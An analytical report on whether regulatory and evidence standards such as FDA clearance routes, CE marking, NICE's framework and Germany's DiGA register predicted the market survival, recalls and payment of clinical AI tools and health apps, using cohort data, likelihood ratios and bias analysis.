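# How well health-technology evidence standards predicted which AI tools survived

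## What evidence standards certify and what survival means

Regulators, insurers and health systems ask for evidence before they let a medical app or AI tool onto the market, recommend it to doctors or pay for it. An evidence standard sets out what proof a tool needs. Does meeting one predict whether the tool survives? The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Pear Therapeutics clearance, or permission to market a device, for an app that treats addiction, but the company went bankrupt in 2023. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, spread through American hospitals without needing clearance.

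Pear's app was a digital therapeutic, which is software that itself treats a diagnosed condition. Many digital therapeutics contain little or no AI. The scribes are clinical AI, which is software that uses machine learning to detect, predict, document or advise in patient care. Some of the same rules apply to both, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that they will fail for the same reasons.

### What each standard asks for

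Almost every AI device on the American market came through the route known as 510(k). The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". The FDA's *Premarket Notification Procedures* (2015) requires both devices to have the same intended use. That is enough unless the technology differs, in which case the maker must also supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA requires clinical data only where it thinks them necessary.

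A 510(k) clearance means that a product is about as safe and effective as something hospitals can already buy, but not that the earlier product ever helped patients. Under the same regulation, a maker may not present clearance as official approval, a ban still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. The review is still substantial. The average 510(k) submission runs to more than 1,000 pages, over twice the 2009 figure, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

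The maker of a low-to-moderate-risk device with no predicate can file a De Novo request instead. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* lists the conditions for a grant: reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and probable benefits that outweigh the probable risks. The FDA therefore judges the device on its own merits, but it requires only probable benefit, which may not appear in ordinary care.

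A De Novo grant also affects later products, because the new device can serve as a predicate for them. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) followed a 2018 grant for software that alerts stroke teams when a CT scan seems to show a blocked large artery in the brain. By mid-2026 the FDA had cleared 85 further products or versions by 510(k) under the same product code, from 27 groups of manufacturers. The 510(k) route did not require any of those manufacturers to show again that stroke alerts help patients.

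Premarket approval is the most demanding American route, and the FDA reserves it for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. The maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, not by comparison with a predicate. Approval is therefore much stronger evidence than a 510(k) that a device works, though only in its stated use. It doesn't show whether hospitals will want the device or who will pay for it. The American rules are also unfinished. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, asking how it should assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

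In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark to sell a medical device. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) described CE marking as regulating safety and contrasted it with NICE's own framework, which is about effectiveness. That contrast was sharper under the older European directive. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a clinical evaluation that weighs benefit against risk. An independent "notified body" must also check the file of most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. A CE mark is therefore decent evidence that a product is acceptably safe and performs as its maker intends, but a buyer still has to find out whether the product beats usual care and is worth the money.

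The British framework is for that buyer. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are good value. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sorts products into three tiers by their potential risk:

- Tier A is for software that saves money or staff time and has no measurable effect on individual patients, such as an electronic prescribing system that gives no advice about the patient.
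- Tier B is for messaging, health diaries and general health information. A mood diary belongs here, provided that it doesn't automatically share its entries with a clinician.
- Tier C is for products that inform or drive care decisions, diagnose, or treat. One of NICE's examples is image analysis that guides treatment in acute stroke.

Most of the 21 standards apply to every tier. All makers, for instance, should show real-world evidence that the claimed benefits can be achieved in practice, supply a budget impact analysis, and agree a plan with the buyer for measuring usage over time. Only tier C products need evidence of effectiveness as such. The version that Unsworth and colleagues described required published comparative studies for the top tier and no published evidence for the lowest. In August 2022, NICE added requirements for AI that keeps learning after release, according to its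 *Update information*.

A product that meets the framework is likely to work and to be reasonable value for the NHS. But the framework isn't compulsory, so NHS buyers can pass over a product that meets every standard or buy one that meets few.

In Germany, doctors can prescribe a health app, known as a DiGA, and statutory insurers must pay for it once it is on a national register. To secure a permanent listing, the maker must prove a "positive care effect", though some apps are listed provisionally before they have that proof. German law accepts either a medical benefit (better health, a shorter illness, longer survival or a better quality of life) or an improvement in how care works for the patient, such as easier access or better adherence to treatment. A permanent listing therefore shows that patients with the app did better on some recognised measure than patients without it. It doesn't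 show how many doctors will prescribe the app, how long patients will keep using it, or whether the price will cover the maker's costs.

### Six levels of efficacy

These standards differ in how far they follow a tool's effects. Fryback and Thornbury's six-level scale of evidence for imaging tests, from *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991), makes the differences easier to see. The stroke-alert software from the De Novo example can illustrate all six levels.

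| Efficacy level | What a study at this level asks | Example: stroke-alert software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the equipment work? | The program processes scans from all the hospital's machines within minutes |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does it tell sick from healthy? | Its alerts agree with expert readings of the same scans |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change what the doctor believes? | A neurologist who doubted a stroke now thinks one likely |
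| 4. Therapeutic | Does it change the treatment? | More patients have the clot removed, or have it removed sooner |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients better off? | Fewer patients are disabled three months later |
| 6. Societal | Is it worth the cost to society? | The disability avoided justifies what the health system spends |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. In the stroke example, an alert with 95% sensitivity can still fail at later levels. It changes nobody's mind if the radiologist has already seen the blockage. If it does change the neurologist's mind, the neurologist can do little if the hospital has no team to remove clots at night. Even treatment that starts ten minutes sooner may not save enough brain tissue to make a noticeable difference three months later.

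On this scale, the evidence in a 510(k) file is mostly at levels 1 and 2. NICE's requirements for tier C point towards level 5, and the cost-effectiveness analysis it requests when the financial risk is higher belongs to level 6. The German rule is harder to place because a medical benefit is level 5, while better access or adherence is closer to level 4. Digital therapeutics fit the scale only loosely, since they treat rather than diagnose. Levels 2 and 3 barely apply to an insomnia app, and a trial of its effect on sleep is level 5 evidence.

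None of the six levels covers whether anyone routinely uses the software or whether the company that wrote it can afford to keep operating.

### Five outcomes

A health tool's survival can mean any of five outcomes. Listing means the tool is still on the market. Solvency means its maker is still in business. Payment means an insurer, a hospital or a patient is paying for it. Use means clinicians or patients work with it in practice. Benefit means patients are better off than they would have been without it.

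Suppose a start-up gets a 510(k) clearance for a new stroke-alert program based on a test on 600 stored scans, in which the program caught 92% of the blockages. Five years later the start-up has gone bankrupt, but a scanner manufacturer has bought the program and still sells it. Forty hospitals pay for an annual licence. Logs from those hospitals show that stroke teams open about one alert in ten, because the radiographer rings them first. Nobody has compared how patients fare with and without the program.

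The program passes the listing test and fails the solvency test. Whether it passes on payment depends on whether the forecaster specified beforehand that forty hospitals would be enough. It fails on use by most reasonable thresholds. There is no result on benefit, which doesn't count as a failure, though the low use makes a large benefit doubtful. It is therefore true both that the company collapsed and that forty hospitals rely on its product. The 92% figure was also correct, but it isn't direct evidence for or against either claim.

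The outcomes also depend on one another less than one might expect. A hospital can pay for software that nobody opens, and a free tool can be in constant use while its maker runs out of money. Clinicians can like a tool that doesn't help patients, and a tool that helped patients in a trial can become unavailable when its maker closes. A forecast of "survival" therefore needs a specific outcome, a date, and a criterion for deciding whether the outcome occurred. For example, "in use in 2029" might mean that one hospital has a licence, or that alerts are opened for half of all eligible scans.

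In the United States, the FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, and each entry records a decision the agency made on a certain date. Alshahrani describes six fields per entry: the date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code. None of these fields shows whether the product is still for sale, so presence on the list should not be treated as proof that it is.

### How many devices, and how many tested on patients

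Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 entries on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 came through 510(k), 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. Nearly a quarter of the entries (331) were from 2025 alone. Using a copy of the list made in October 2026, Alshahrani counted 1,614 entries up to the end of June 2026, with 1,553 through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. That copy has 1,433 entries up to the end of 2025, three more than Golshani and Joseph counted. The FDA sometimes adds devices late, so a small difference is expected.

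These are counts of clearances, not products, and each newly cleared version gets its own entry. The triage company Aidoc had 35 entries for six product names. After merging such repeats, Alshahrani counted about 1,195 separate devices.

The mix matters even more for estimating a base rate, the share of comparable past tools that reached a given outcome. About a quarter of the entries (399) are for ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, and seven large manufacturers hold 72% of those. A CT scanner from a firm of that size will probably stay on sale for reasons that have little to do with its AI. But 325 of the 559 manufacturer groups have only one entry. I expect a listing or solvency rate calculated from the whole list to overstate the prospects of a start-up with one standalone program.

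Clearance is a poor guide to how a device was tested. RAPS (2025) reported on a study of 903 AI devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study available at the time of clearance. Such a study may measure only accuracy, so the share with evidence about patients' health is smaller.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to count how many cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes. They took the devices on the FDA's list and in a radiology catalogue up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", collected the trial registrations linked from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and then looked for publications from those trials. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and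 twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. For three devices, the primary endpoint was something patients would notice: death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life.

Of the other 31 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the main endpoint, and three used a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. Only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had any registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiology devices.

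The count of three devices is probably too low. A trial that began after clearance may have no link on the FDA's page, some of those pages were not fully accessible, and a trial with deaths as a secondary endpoint would not count. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, because the method can only establish that three devices had a *traceable* trial of this kind. But the finding doesn't depend on the exact number. If the search missed nine out of every ten trials, the true figure would be 30 devices, or about 2%. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not run the same search on devices without AI, so their figures can't show whether AI devices are unusually badly tested or typical of medical devices.

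Level 5 evidence is too rare among cleared AI devices for a forecaster to sort them by it. The forecaster will usually have an accuracy study, and the forecast has to start from that study.

### What the standards are for

The FDA describes its job as protecting patients from risk while giving them timely access to safe and effective devices. NICE wrote its framework to help NHS buyers and to show companies what evidence those buyers want. The German rule determines which apps insurers must fund. Nobody wrote these rules to forecast which companies would stay solvent or which products doctors would like, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking such forecasts. NICE comes closest, since it asks companies to describe the uptake they expect, but each company makes that forecast about its own product.

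A standard can serve its purpose without predicting commercial success. If FDA reviewers keep a dangerous stroke program off the market, they have done what Congress asked, even if every stroke program they clear fails commercially. Safety records are a better test of their work. The FDA reports that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year have a recall in its two more serious classes. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The two figures are not comparable because the first is an annual rate and the second covers each device's whole time on the market. Neither has much to do with whether hospitals use the products.

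Thin public evidence doesn't prove that the FDA failed at its own task. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the agency also monitors devices through channels the public cannot see. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez described clearance from the buyer's side as "the beginning of due diligence, not the end."

The reverse mistake is to credit a standard with predicting an outcome that the law guarantees. German insurers must pay for any app on the register, so listing predicts payment regardless of the quality of the trial behind it. Listing predicts use or solvency only if something about the evidence, or about the companies able to produce it, influences what doctors and patients do next.

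## How to test whether evidence predicted survival

A list of failed companies can't show whether evidence helps a product survive, and neither can a list of successful ones. The test needs a cohort, a group of products that somebody wrote down before anyone knew how they would fare, and then followed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a start date and list every product that met some condition on that date, such as holding a CE mark.
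2. Record the evidence each product had on the start date, and ignore anything published later.
3. Pick one outcome and an end date, and find out what happened to every product on the list.
4. Cross-tabulate, which means counting four groups: survivors with the evidence, survivors without it, lost products with it and lost products without it.
5. Compare the survival rate (the share of products that reached the outcome) with and without the evidence, and calculate a likelihood ratio.

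The likelihood ratio is the share of survivors that had the evidence, divided by the share of lost products that had it. If 60% of survivors and 20% of lost products had a trial, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that trials were equally common in both groups, so knowing whether a product had one should not change the forecast. A forecast should start from the base rate, which is the survival rate of the whole cohort.

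Steps 1 and 3 are harder than they sound. Alshahrani notes that the FDA adds some devices to its AI list late. Filtering today's list for clearances up to 2020 will therefore give a slightly different cohort from a copy saved in 2020, which is the better source.

The choice of outcome can even reverse the answer. Larsen, Nicholas and Christensen (2016), in *Quantifying App Store Dynamics*, searched the Australian Apple and Google app stores for "depression" every day for nine months in 2015. When an app dropped out of the results, their script checked whether people could still download it. On Android, 58% of the clinically relevant apps were still in the search results at the end, compared with 17% of the irrelevant ones (many developers tag apps loosely). But only 66% of the relevant apps could still be downloaded, compared with 84% of the irrelevant ones. Relevance isn't evidence of benefit,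 and the stores have changed since 2015, but the choice of outcome in step 3 still matters because two reasonable meanings of "still listed" gave opposite results.

### The European radiology cohort

The best available data for such a test comes from European radiology. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 AI products that had a CE mark by April 2020. No public database of CE marks existed, so they gathered names from congress exhibitor lists, online marketplaces and news, and asked the makers for certificates. They looked for peer-reviewed papers, up to May 2020, that tested each product on data its maker had not used for training, and found at least one for 36 of the 100 products. For 18 products, a paper went beyond accuracy and assessed efficacy at level 3 or higher.

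The cohort can show whether published evidence predicted survival among CE-marked products, but not whether the CE mark itself did, because all 100 products had one.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for March 2023, in a paper with the same main title. Of the original 100 products, 85 remained, and 39% of those already had papers in 2020. Only 33 out of 85 rounds to 39%, so 33 of the 36 products with papers remained and three did not. The same arithmetic works for the efficacy levels.

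| Best published evidence in 2020 | Products in 2020 | Remaining in March 2023 | Survival rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 64 | 52 | 81% | 0.8 |
| Any papers | 36 | 33 | 92% | 1.9 |
| Papers at levels 1 and 2 only | 18 | 16 | 89% | 1.4 |
| A paper at level 3 or higher | 18 | 17 | 94% | 3.0 |
| Whole cohort | 100 | 85 | 85% | |

Neither team published this table, which is this report's own reconstruction from rounded percentages. The ratio of 1.9 is the share of survivors with papers (33 of 85, or 39%) divided by the share of lost products with papers (3 of 15, or 20%).

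To use the ratio, a forecaster first converts the base rate to odds. A survival rate of 85% is odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying by 1.9 gives about 11 to 1, or 92%, the rate in the table. For a riskier kind of product with a base rate of 50%, the same ratio would raise the forecast to about 66%. That increase is useful, but a product with a low base rate would still be unlikely to survive.

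Products with papers survived more often than those without, and survival rose with the level of the evidence, but the numbers are tiny. If papers had nothing to do with survival, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in four (by Fisher's exact test, the usual check for small tables). The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.5. If two more products with papers had disappeared, and two fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.1. The figure of 3.0 for higher-level evidence depends on a single product that disappeared.

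A cohort would need about 170 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The 2023 review could serve as a new cohort, but its 173 products, 66% of which had papers, would be too few. Two or three such cohorts combined might be enough.

There is also some doubt about what happened to the 15. Antonissen and colleagues report that 13 products had been discontinued or were missing from the online register they used. Another six had merged into four larger products, which reduced the count by the other two. Merging doesn't mean that a tool failed. The Spanish company Quibim, for example, combined several small tools into single products for the brain, liver and prostate. If the merged products count as survivors, the base rate rises to 87%. The likelihood ratio for papers could then be from 1.6 to 5.2, depending on which of the merged tools had papers in 2020.

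Absence from the register also doesn't prove that a product is off the market. van Leeuwen and colleagues mention that some companies refused to appear on the website. A product can also seem discontinued because its name has changed. The supplement from Antonissen and colleagues lists a new product or company name for about twenty of the 85 survivors, although some of the changes are as small as a hyphen. In 2020, the Dutch company Aidence was selling a lung program called Veye Chest. The program now belongs to DeepHealth and is called Saige Lung. Someone searching for the old name could easily have recorded it in the table as discontinued.

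Even a reliable difference in survival between products with and without papers wouldn't prove that the papers caused it. Of the 94 products with a known launch date, 64 had launched since the start of 2018. Older products had more time to accumulate papers and had perhaps already passed their riskiest years. Having papers could simply mean that a product was older or that its maker had money. Products from one company also tend to survive or disappear together. JLK, a South Korean firm, had eight products on the list at both dates, and the 2023 search found no new papers about any of them. Their survival seems to reflect one decision by the company rather than eight independent outcomes.

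Having many papers doesn't seem to have protected products from being discontinued, which is another reason against simply adding up papers. Antonissen and colleagues removed 19 of the original 237 papers because they concerned discontinued products. At most three of those products had any papers, so those with papers averaged at least six each. The average for all 36 products with papers was between six and seven.

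Based on this cohort, a ratio between 1 and 2 seems sensible for a forecast about listing. The table does not cover payment, use or benefit.

### The same products, measured too late

By March 2023, 81% of the 85 surviving products had peer-reviewed papers, up from 39% in 2020. The share with evidence at level 3 or higher rose from 20% to 43% over the same period. These increases may suggest that the products with evidence were the ones that survived, but they don't establish it.

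But suppose a forecaster had only the 2023 figures for the survivors. About 69 of the 85 survivors had papers by then, compared with three of the 15 lost products. The survival rate would appear to be 96% for products with papers (69 of 72) and 57% for those without (16 of 28). The likelihood ratio would be about 4, and the difference would easily be statistically significant.

The difference arises because 36 of the survivors published their first paper after 2020, while the lost products were disappearing, and not because the products changed. A product that closed in 2021 could not publish in 2022. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It has made some drugs appear to save lives, because only patients who lived long enough could collect the prescription.

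The bias affects any comparison that starts from a product's current website or publication list. A forecaster who counts companies' trials today will almost always find that those with more trials have lasted longer. The comparison has to use only evidence available by the start date, even if that excludes a good trial published a month later.

### Start-ups, trials and funding

Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) studied a broader group in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*. They chose 224 companies selling products for prevention, diagnosis or treatment from a database of American digital health companies that have raised at least $2 million. Rock Health, a venture fund and advisory firm, keeps the database. Each company's "clinical robustness" score was the number of its FDA filings plus the number of its trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry.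 A company with one 510(k) filing and two trials scores 3.

Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored zero, the median was 1, and 45 companies (20%) scored 5 or more. Day and colleagues then compared the score with the money each company had raised. A straight-line relationship with the score accounted for 8% of the variation in funding (an r-squared of 0.08). The r-squared was 0.18 for company age and 0.02 for the number of clinical claims on the company's website.

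Day and colleagues describe all three results as no correlation, which is slightly too strong. An r-squared of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.28, which is unlikely to be pure chance with 224 companies, although a few companies with very high scores or very large sums could produce it. The relationship is still weak enough that funding is poor evidence that a product has trials behind it, and vice versa. Companies may simply accumulate filings and trials as they get older, which would explain the somewhat stronger link with age.

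The score is crude because it gives a failed trial the same credit as a successful one, and a routine 510(k) for a new version the same credit as a randomised trial. Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023), in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*, objected that it is also too narrow. Many digital health companies provide services that need no FDA clearance, so they unfairly lose half the available points. Marshall and colleagues wanted the score to include accreditations, outside validation of a company's methods, and peer-reviewed studies that aren't on the registry. They cited their own randomised trial, which reduced antibiotic prescribing. They work for Included Health, a virtual care company that would score better under their rules, but they are right about services. Accreditation is a weaker candidate because it mostly concerns how an organisation runs, not whether its patients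 improve.

The more serious problem for a forecaster is that funding measures what investors expected when they paid, not whether the company survived. A company can raise a lot and still close, while one that has raised little may be supporting itself comfortably through sales. Day and colleagues also collected the scores and funding totals at about the same time, in the summer of 2021, so their study couldn't show what happened next. But their data would be a good start for a cohort. Someone could take the 2021 scores unchanged, check which of the 224 companies are still trading, and fill in the four groups.

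The base rate of failure for such companies depends on how acquisitions are counted. In *A digital health industry cohort across the health continuum*, Cohen, Dorsey and colleagues (2020) looked at 702 companies from the same Rock Health database at the end of 2018. They classed 607 (86.5%) as active, 62 (8.8%) as acquired, 22 (3.1%) as defunct and 11 as other. An acquisition may be a success for the founders or a rescue at a low price. Counting acquisitions as failures raises the failure rate from 3% to 12%, so the forecaster has to decide how to treat them before looking at the results.

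*Populations and Health Domains Served by Direct-to-Consumer Digital Health Companies* (Nagappan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the database and kept the 478 companies that sell only to consumers. At the end of 2023, 445 (93%) were still operating and 33 had closed. The 93% figure mixes companies that had been running for a decade with others that were barely three years old (2020 was the most common founding year), so it isn't a survival rate over any fixed period. Fourteen of the 33 closures came in 2023. About 459 companies were open when that year began, so roughly 3% closed within twelve months. That one-year rate is more useful for a forecast, though 2023 may have been an unusually bad year. Both studies also leave out companies that folded before raising $2 million.

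### Recalls as a test of safety

Some of the largest studies linking evidence to a later event are about recalls. In a recall, the maker corrects or removes a faulty product, and in many cases the product stays on sale after the fix. A recall is therefore a safety failure, distinct from all five outcomes.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) is the source of the 6% recall rate that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's summaries to classify each device as having no clinical validation, validation on existing data, or a prospective trial. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them.

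Devices without reported validation had higher odds of recall, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after adjusting for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty. An odds ratio is the odds of recall in one group divided by the odds in another. Devices from publicly traded companies had an odds ratio of 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units.

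Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors leads public companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, so a recall could partly reflect commercial success. A forecaster who counted recalls as failures to survive might underrate the products that hospitals rely on most.

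A second study suggests that the link with clinical evidence is real but may be smaller. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024. Recalls affected 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%), and 13 of the 180 for which this information was missing (7.2%). The raw risk was therefore three times as high without a study. The likelihood ratio is smaller, at 1.7 in favour of recall, because about 40% of recalled devices had no study, against 23% of the others.

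Ren and colleagues then used a model of the time to recall to adjust for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference). The hazard is the rate at which recalls occur among devices that have not yet had one. The difference was larger for physical equipment, with recalls affecting 12% of products that combined software with hardware and 2% of standalone software.

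That adjustment may have gone too far. The model included reports of problems after launch, which are one way poor testing leads to a recall. Adjusting for them can hide part of the effect the study set out to measure. The statistical method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero. The true increase in risk for an untested device probably lies between the adjusted figure of about a third and the raw figure of three times.

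The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so they don't independently confirm each other. "Has a clinical study" is also a coarse category. Windecker, Baj and colleagues, who assembled the set of 903 devices for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), found details of the study design for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a study.

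### Following products until they are withdrawn

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a cohort of FDA-cleared AI devices or digital therapeutics until their makers stopped selling them, and compared those withdrawals with the evidence at clearance. Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026) came closest to the first step, establishing what evidence existed at authorisation, in *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*. They found 436 studies of 45 digital therapeutics and compared their dates with each product's first FDA authorisation. For 24 products (53%), no results had appeared by that date. Twenty-one products had a pivotal randomised trial at some point, meaning the main trial for the product's original purpose, but the results had been published by authorisation for only nine.

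This is the right way to record evidence. A forecaster who looked up the pivotal trials today would credit 21 products with evidence that only nine had at the start. But Amyx and colleagues could not find the discontinuation date of every product, so the test still lacks complete survival data. Their sample is also biased towards survivors. It consists of products that received an FDA decision between 2019 and 2022, and 15 of the 45 were first authorised before 2019. Those 15 qualified because their makers were still filing paperwork years later. The 30 newer products would make a less biased cohort, though a small one.

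Consumer apps disappear much faster. In *Stress Management Apps*, Paganini, Meier and colleagues (2023) assessed 121 apps in the spring of 2020 and looked for them again in August 2022, when 46 (38%) had gone. Their search for studies found evidence for 11 of the 121. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how many of those 11 survived, and the totals would be the same if all of them had survived or all had disappeared. The totals do give a base survival rate of 62%, far below the 85% for radiology software over a longer period. Using the radiology rate for a stress app would be a bigger mistake than ignoring the app's trial.

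### Common errors

Five mistakes can make evidence look more or less predictive than it was:

- Survivorship. A radiology product that launched in late 2020 and closed in 2022 appears in neither review. The 88 products that were new to the 2023 list are all survivors, so they can't yield a failure rate.
- Reverse causation. Sales pay for trials, and hospitals that already use a product supply data for papers about it. Makers had some part in 55% of the papers that the 2023 review added.
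- Circular outcomes. A provisional DiGA listing in Germany lasts only if the maker goes on to prove a benefit. Evidence then predicts listing because the law makes it a condition.
- Small numbers. Abulibdeh and colleagues traced only three cleared devices with trials built around patient outcomes. If 85% of devices survive anyway, all three would survive 61% of the time by luck alone.
- Counting only famous cases. Pear Therapeutics had clinical trials and went bankrupt, which fills one place in one of the four groups. The calculation also needs the obscure companies that had trials and carried on, and the ones that closed without ever running a trial.

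## Germany's register of prescribable apps

Germany comes closest to supplying the cohort that the American data lack. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps a public register of every prescribable app (DiGA), with its date of entry and current status. German law also requires the national association of statutory health insurers to report to parliament each year on what its members paid for. The latest report (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026) covers September 2020 to the end of 2025. It gives prices for all 74 apps that ever entered the register and counts the activation codes that patients redeemed. A code usually unlocks an app for 90 days, and the maker can bill the insurer only after the patient enters the code.

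The insurers' association negotiates the prices and wants them lower, so it is not neutral. But it disagrees with the makers only about what the numbers mean. Meskendahl and Bachmann also count 48 permanent listings, 10 provisional ones and 16 deletions in *DiGA-Report 2025*, which they wrote for the makers' association, SVDGV.

### From CE mark to negotiated price

An app reaches its long-term price in five steps:

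1. The maker obtains a CE mark for a device in risk class I, IIa or IIb.
2. The maker applies to BfArM, which has three months to check data protection, usability, technical quality and the evidence of a positive care effect.
3. BfArM lists the app permanently if the maker has proved the effect. If the evidence is only promising, BfArM can list it provisionally for 12 months, and can extend this to 24. Apps in class IIb don't have this option.
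4. The maker sets the price for the first year, subject to a cap for some groups of apps once patients have redeemed more than 2,000 codes.
5. A price negotiated with GKV-Spitzenverband applies from the thirteenth month. If the trial period is still running by then, insurers keep paying the maker's price, and the maker later refunds the difference. An app that fails its trial normally gets a price of zero from the thirteenth month, so the maker owes back everything it received after the first year.

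A provisional listing still requires some evidence. The maker must submit a literature review, an analysis of data from the app itself and a plan for the decisive study. Meskendahl and Bachmann report that the makers of most provisional apps had already submitted results from a randomised trial. Comparing permanent with provisional listings therefore means comparing apps that have proof with apps that have promising data, not with apps that have no evidence.

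The register also leaves out apps that applied but never got in. BfArM's president counted 227 applications up to April 2025, 159 first attempts and 68 resubmissions, in the talk *Digital Health Applications* (Broich, 2025). By then 69 apps had entered the register, fewer than half the number of first attempts, although some applications were probably still under review. Inadequate evidence was the usual obstacle. Among 138 applications that BfArM rejected or makers withdrew by December 2024, 47 had an inadequate analysis of the app's own data and 38 had an inadequate study or study design. Some makers had tried to justify a provisional listing with data on five or nine people.

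### What happened to the 74 apps

Fourteen apps had proof when they entered, and all 14 were still on the register at the end of 2025. The other 60 entered provisionally. Sorting them by the entry dates that Meskendahl and Bachmann list gives this table:

| Year of provisional entry | Apps | Permanent by end of 2025 | Deleted | Still on trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
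| 2022 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 34 | 16 | 10 |

The two sides calculate the trial-period success rate differently. Meskendahl and Bachmann divide the 34 successes by the 50 apps that had finished, which gives 68%. Brecher, Kraft and colleagues (2026), in *Built to Run, but Stuck in First Gear?*, an academic overview of the scheme, repeat the insurers' statement that only half of provisional apps achieved the promised benefit. That is roughly 34 out of 60, which counts apps still on trial as failures.

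Neither figure comes from following a fixed group of apps. Of the 48 apps that entered provisionally from 2020 to 2023, 34 became permanent (71%), and the rate hardly varied from year to year. About 70% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new provisional app will become permanent. The 2024 group may do worse, since three of its eight apps have already left the register and none has become permanent yet, but failures can show up sooner than successes. GKV-Spitzenverband adds that one in five of the 34 permanent apps stayed listed only with a narrower scope than it had at first.

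Fourteen of the 48 permanent apps had proof at entry, and none of the 16 deleted apps did. This gives an infinite likelihood ratio for permanent listing, but the result is largely circular because apps without proof must eventually leave the register. The ratio therefore can't be assumed to hold in a market without such a rule.

The small sample also weakens the record of 14 out of 14, which is compatible with any failure rate up to roughly 19%. At that rate, a group of 14 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no departures from the register. Four of the 14 entered in April 2024 or later and have had little time to fail. For the ten older apps alone, the upper limit rises to 26%.

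A better test is whether apps stay on the register after BfArM has accepted their proof, however they entered it. Makers can ask BfArM to remove an app, and they have reason to consider it because negotiation has cut prices by an average of 59%. None of the 48 permanent apps had left by the end of 2025. That is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, though many had been permanent for only a year or two.

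### Early proof did not earn a better price

GKV-Spitzenverband has a negotiated or arbitrated price for 40 apps. The 12 that had proof when they entered the register average 227.66 euros for 90 days, and the 28 that supplied it later average 227.28 euros. The price ranges mostly overlap, from 185 to 243 euros for the first group and from 189 to 260 euros for the second.

All 40 apps had proved a benefit by the time their price was settled, so the comparison is between early and late proof. Insurers don't pay extra to a maker that finished its trial before launch. Evidence still affects payment, because an app without proof of benefit normally gets nothing from the thirteenth month on.

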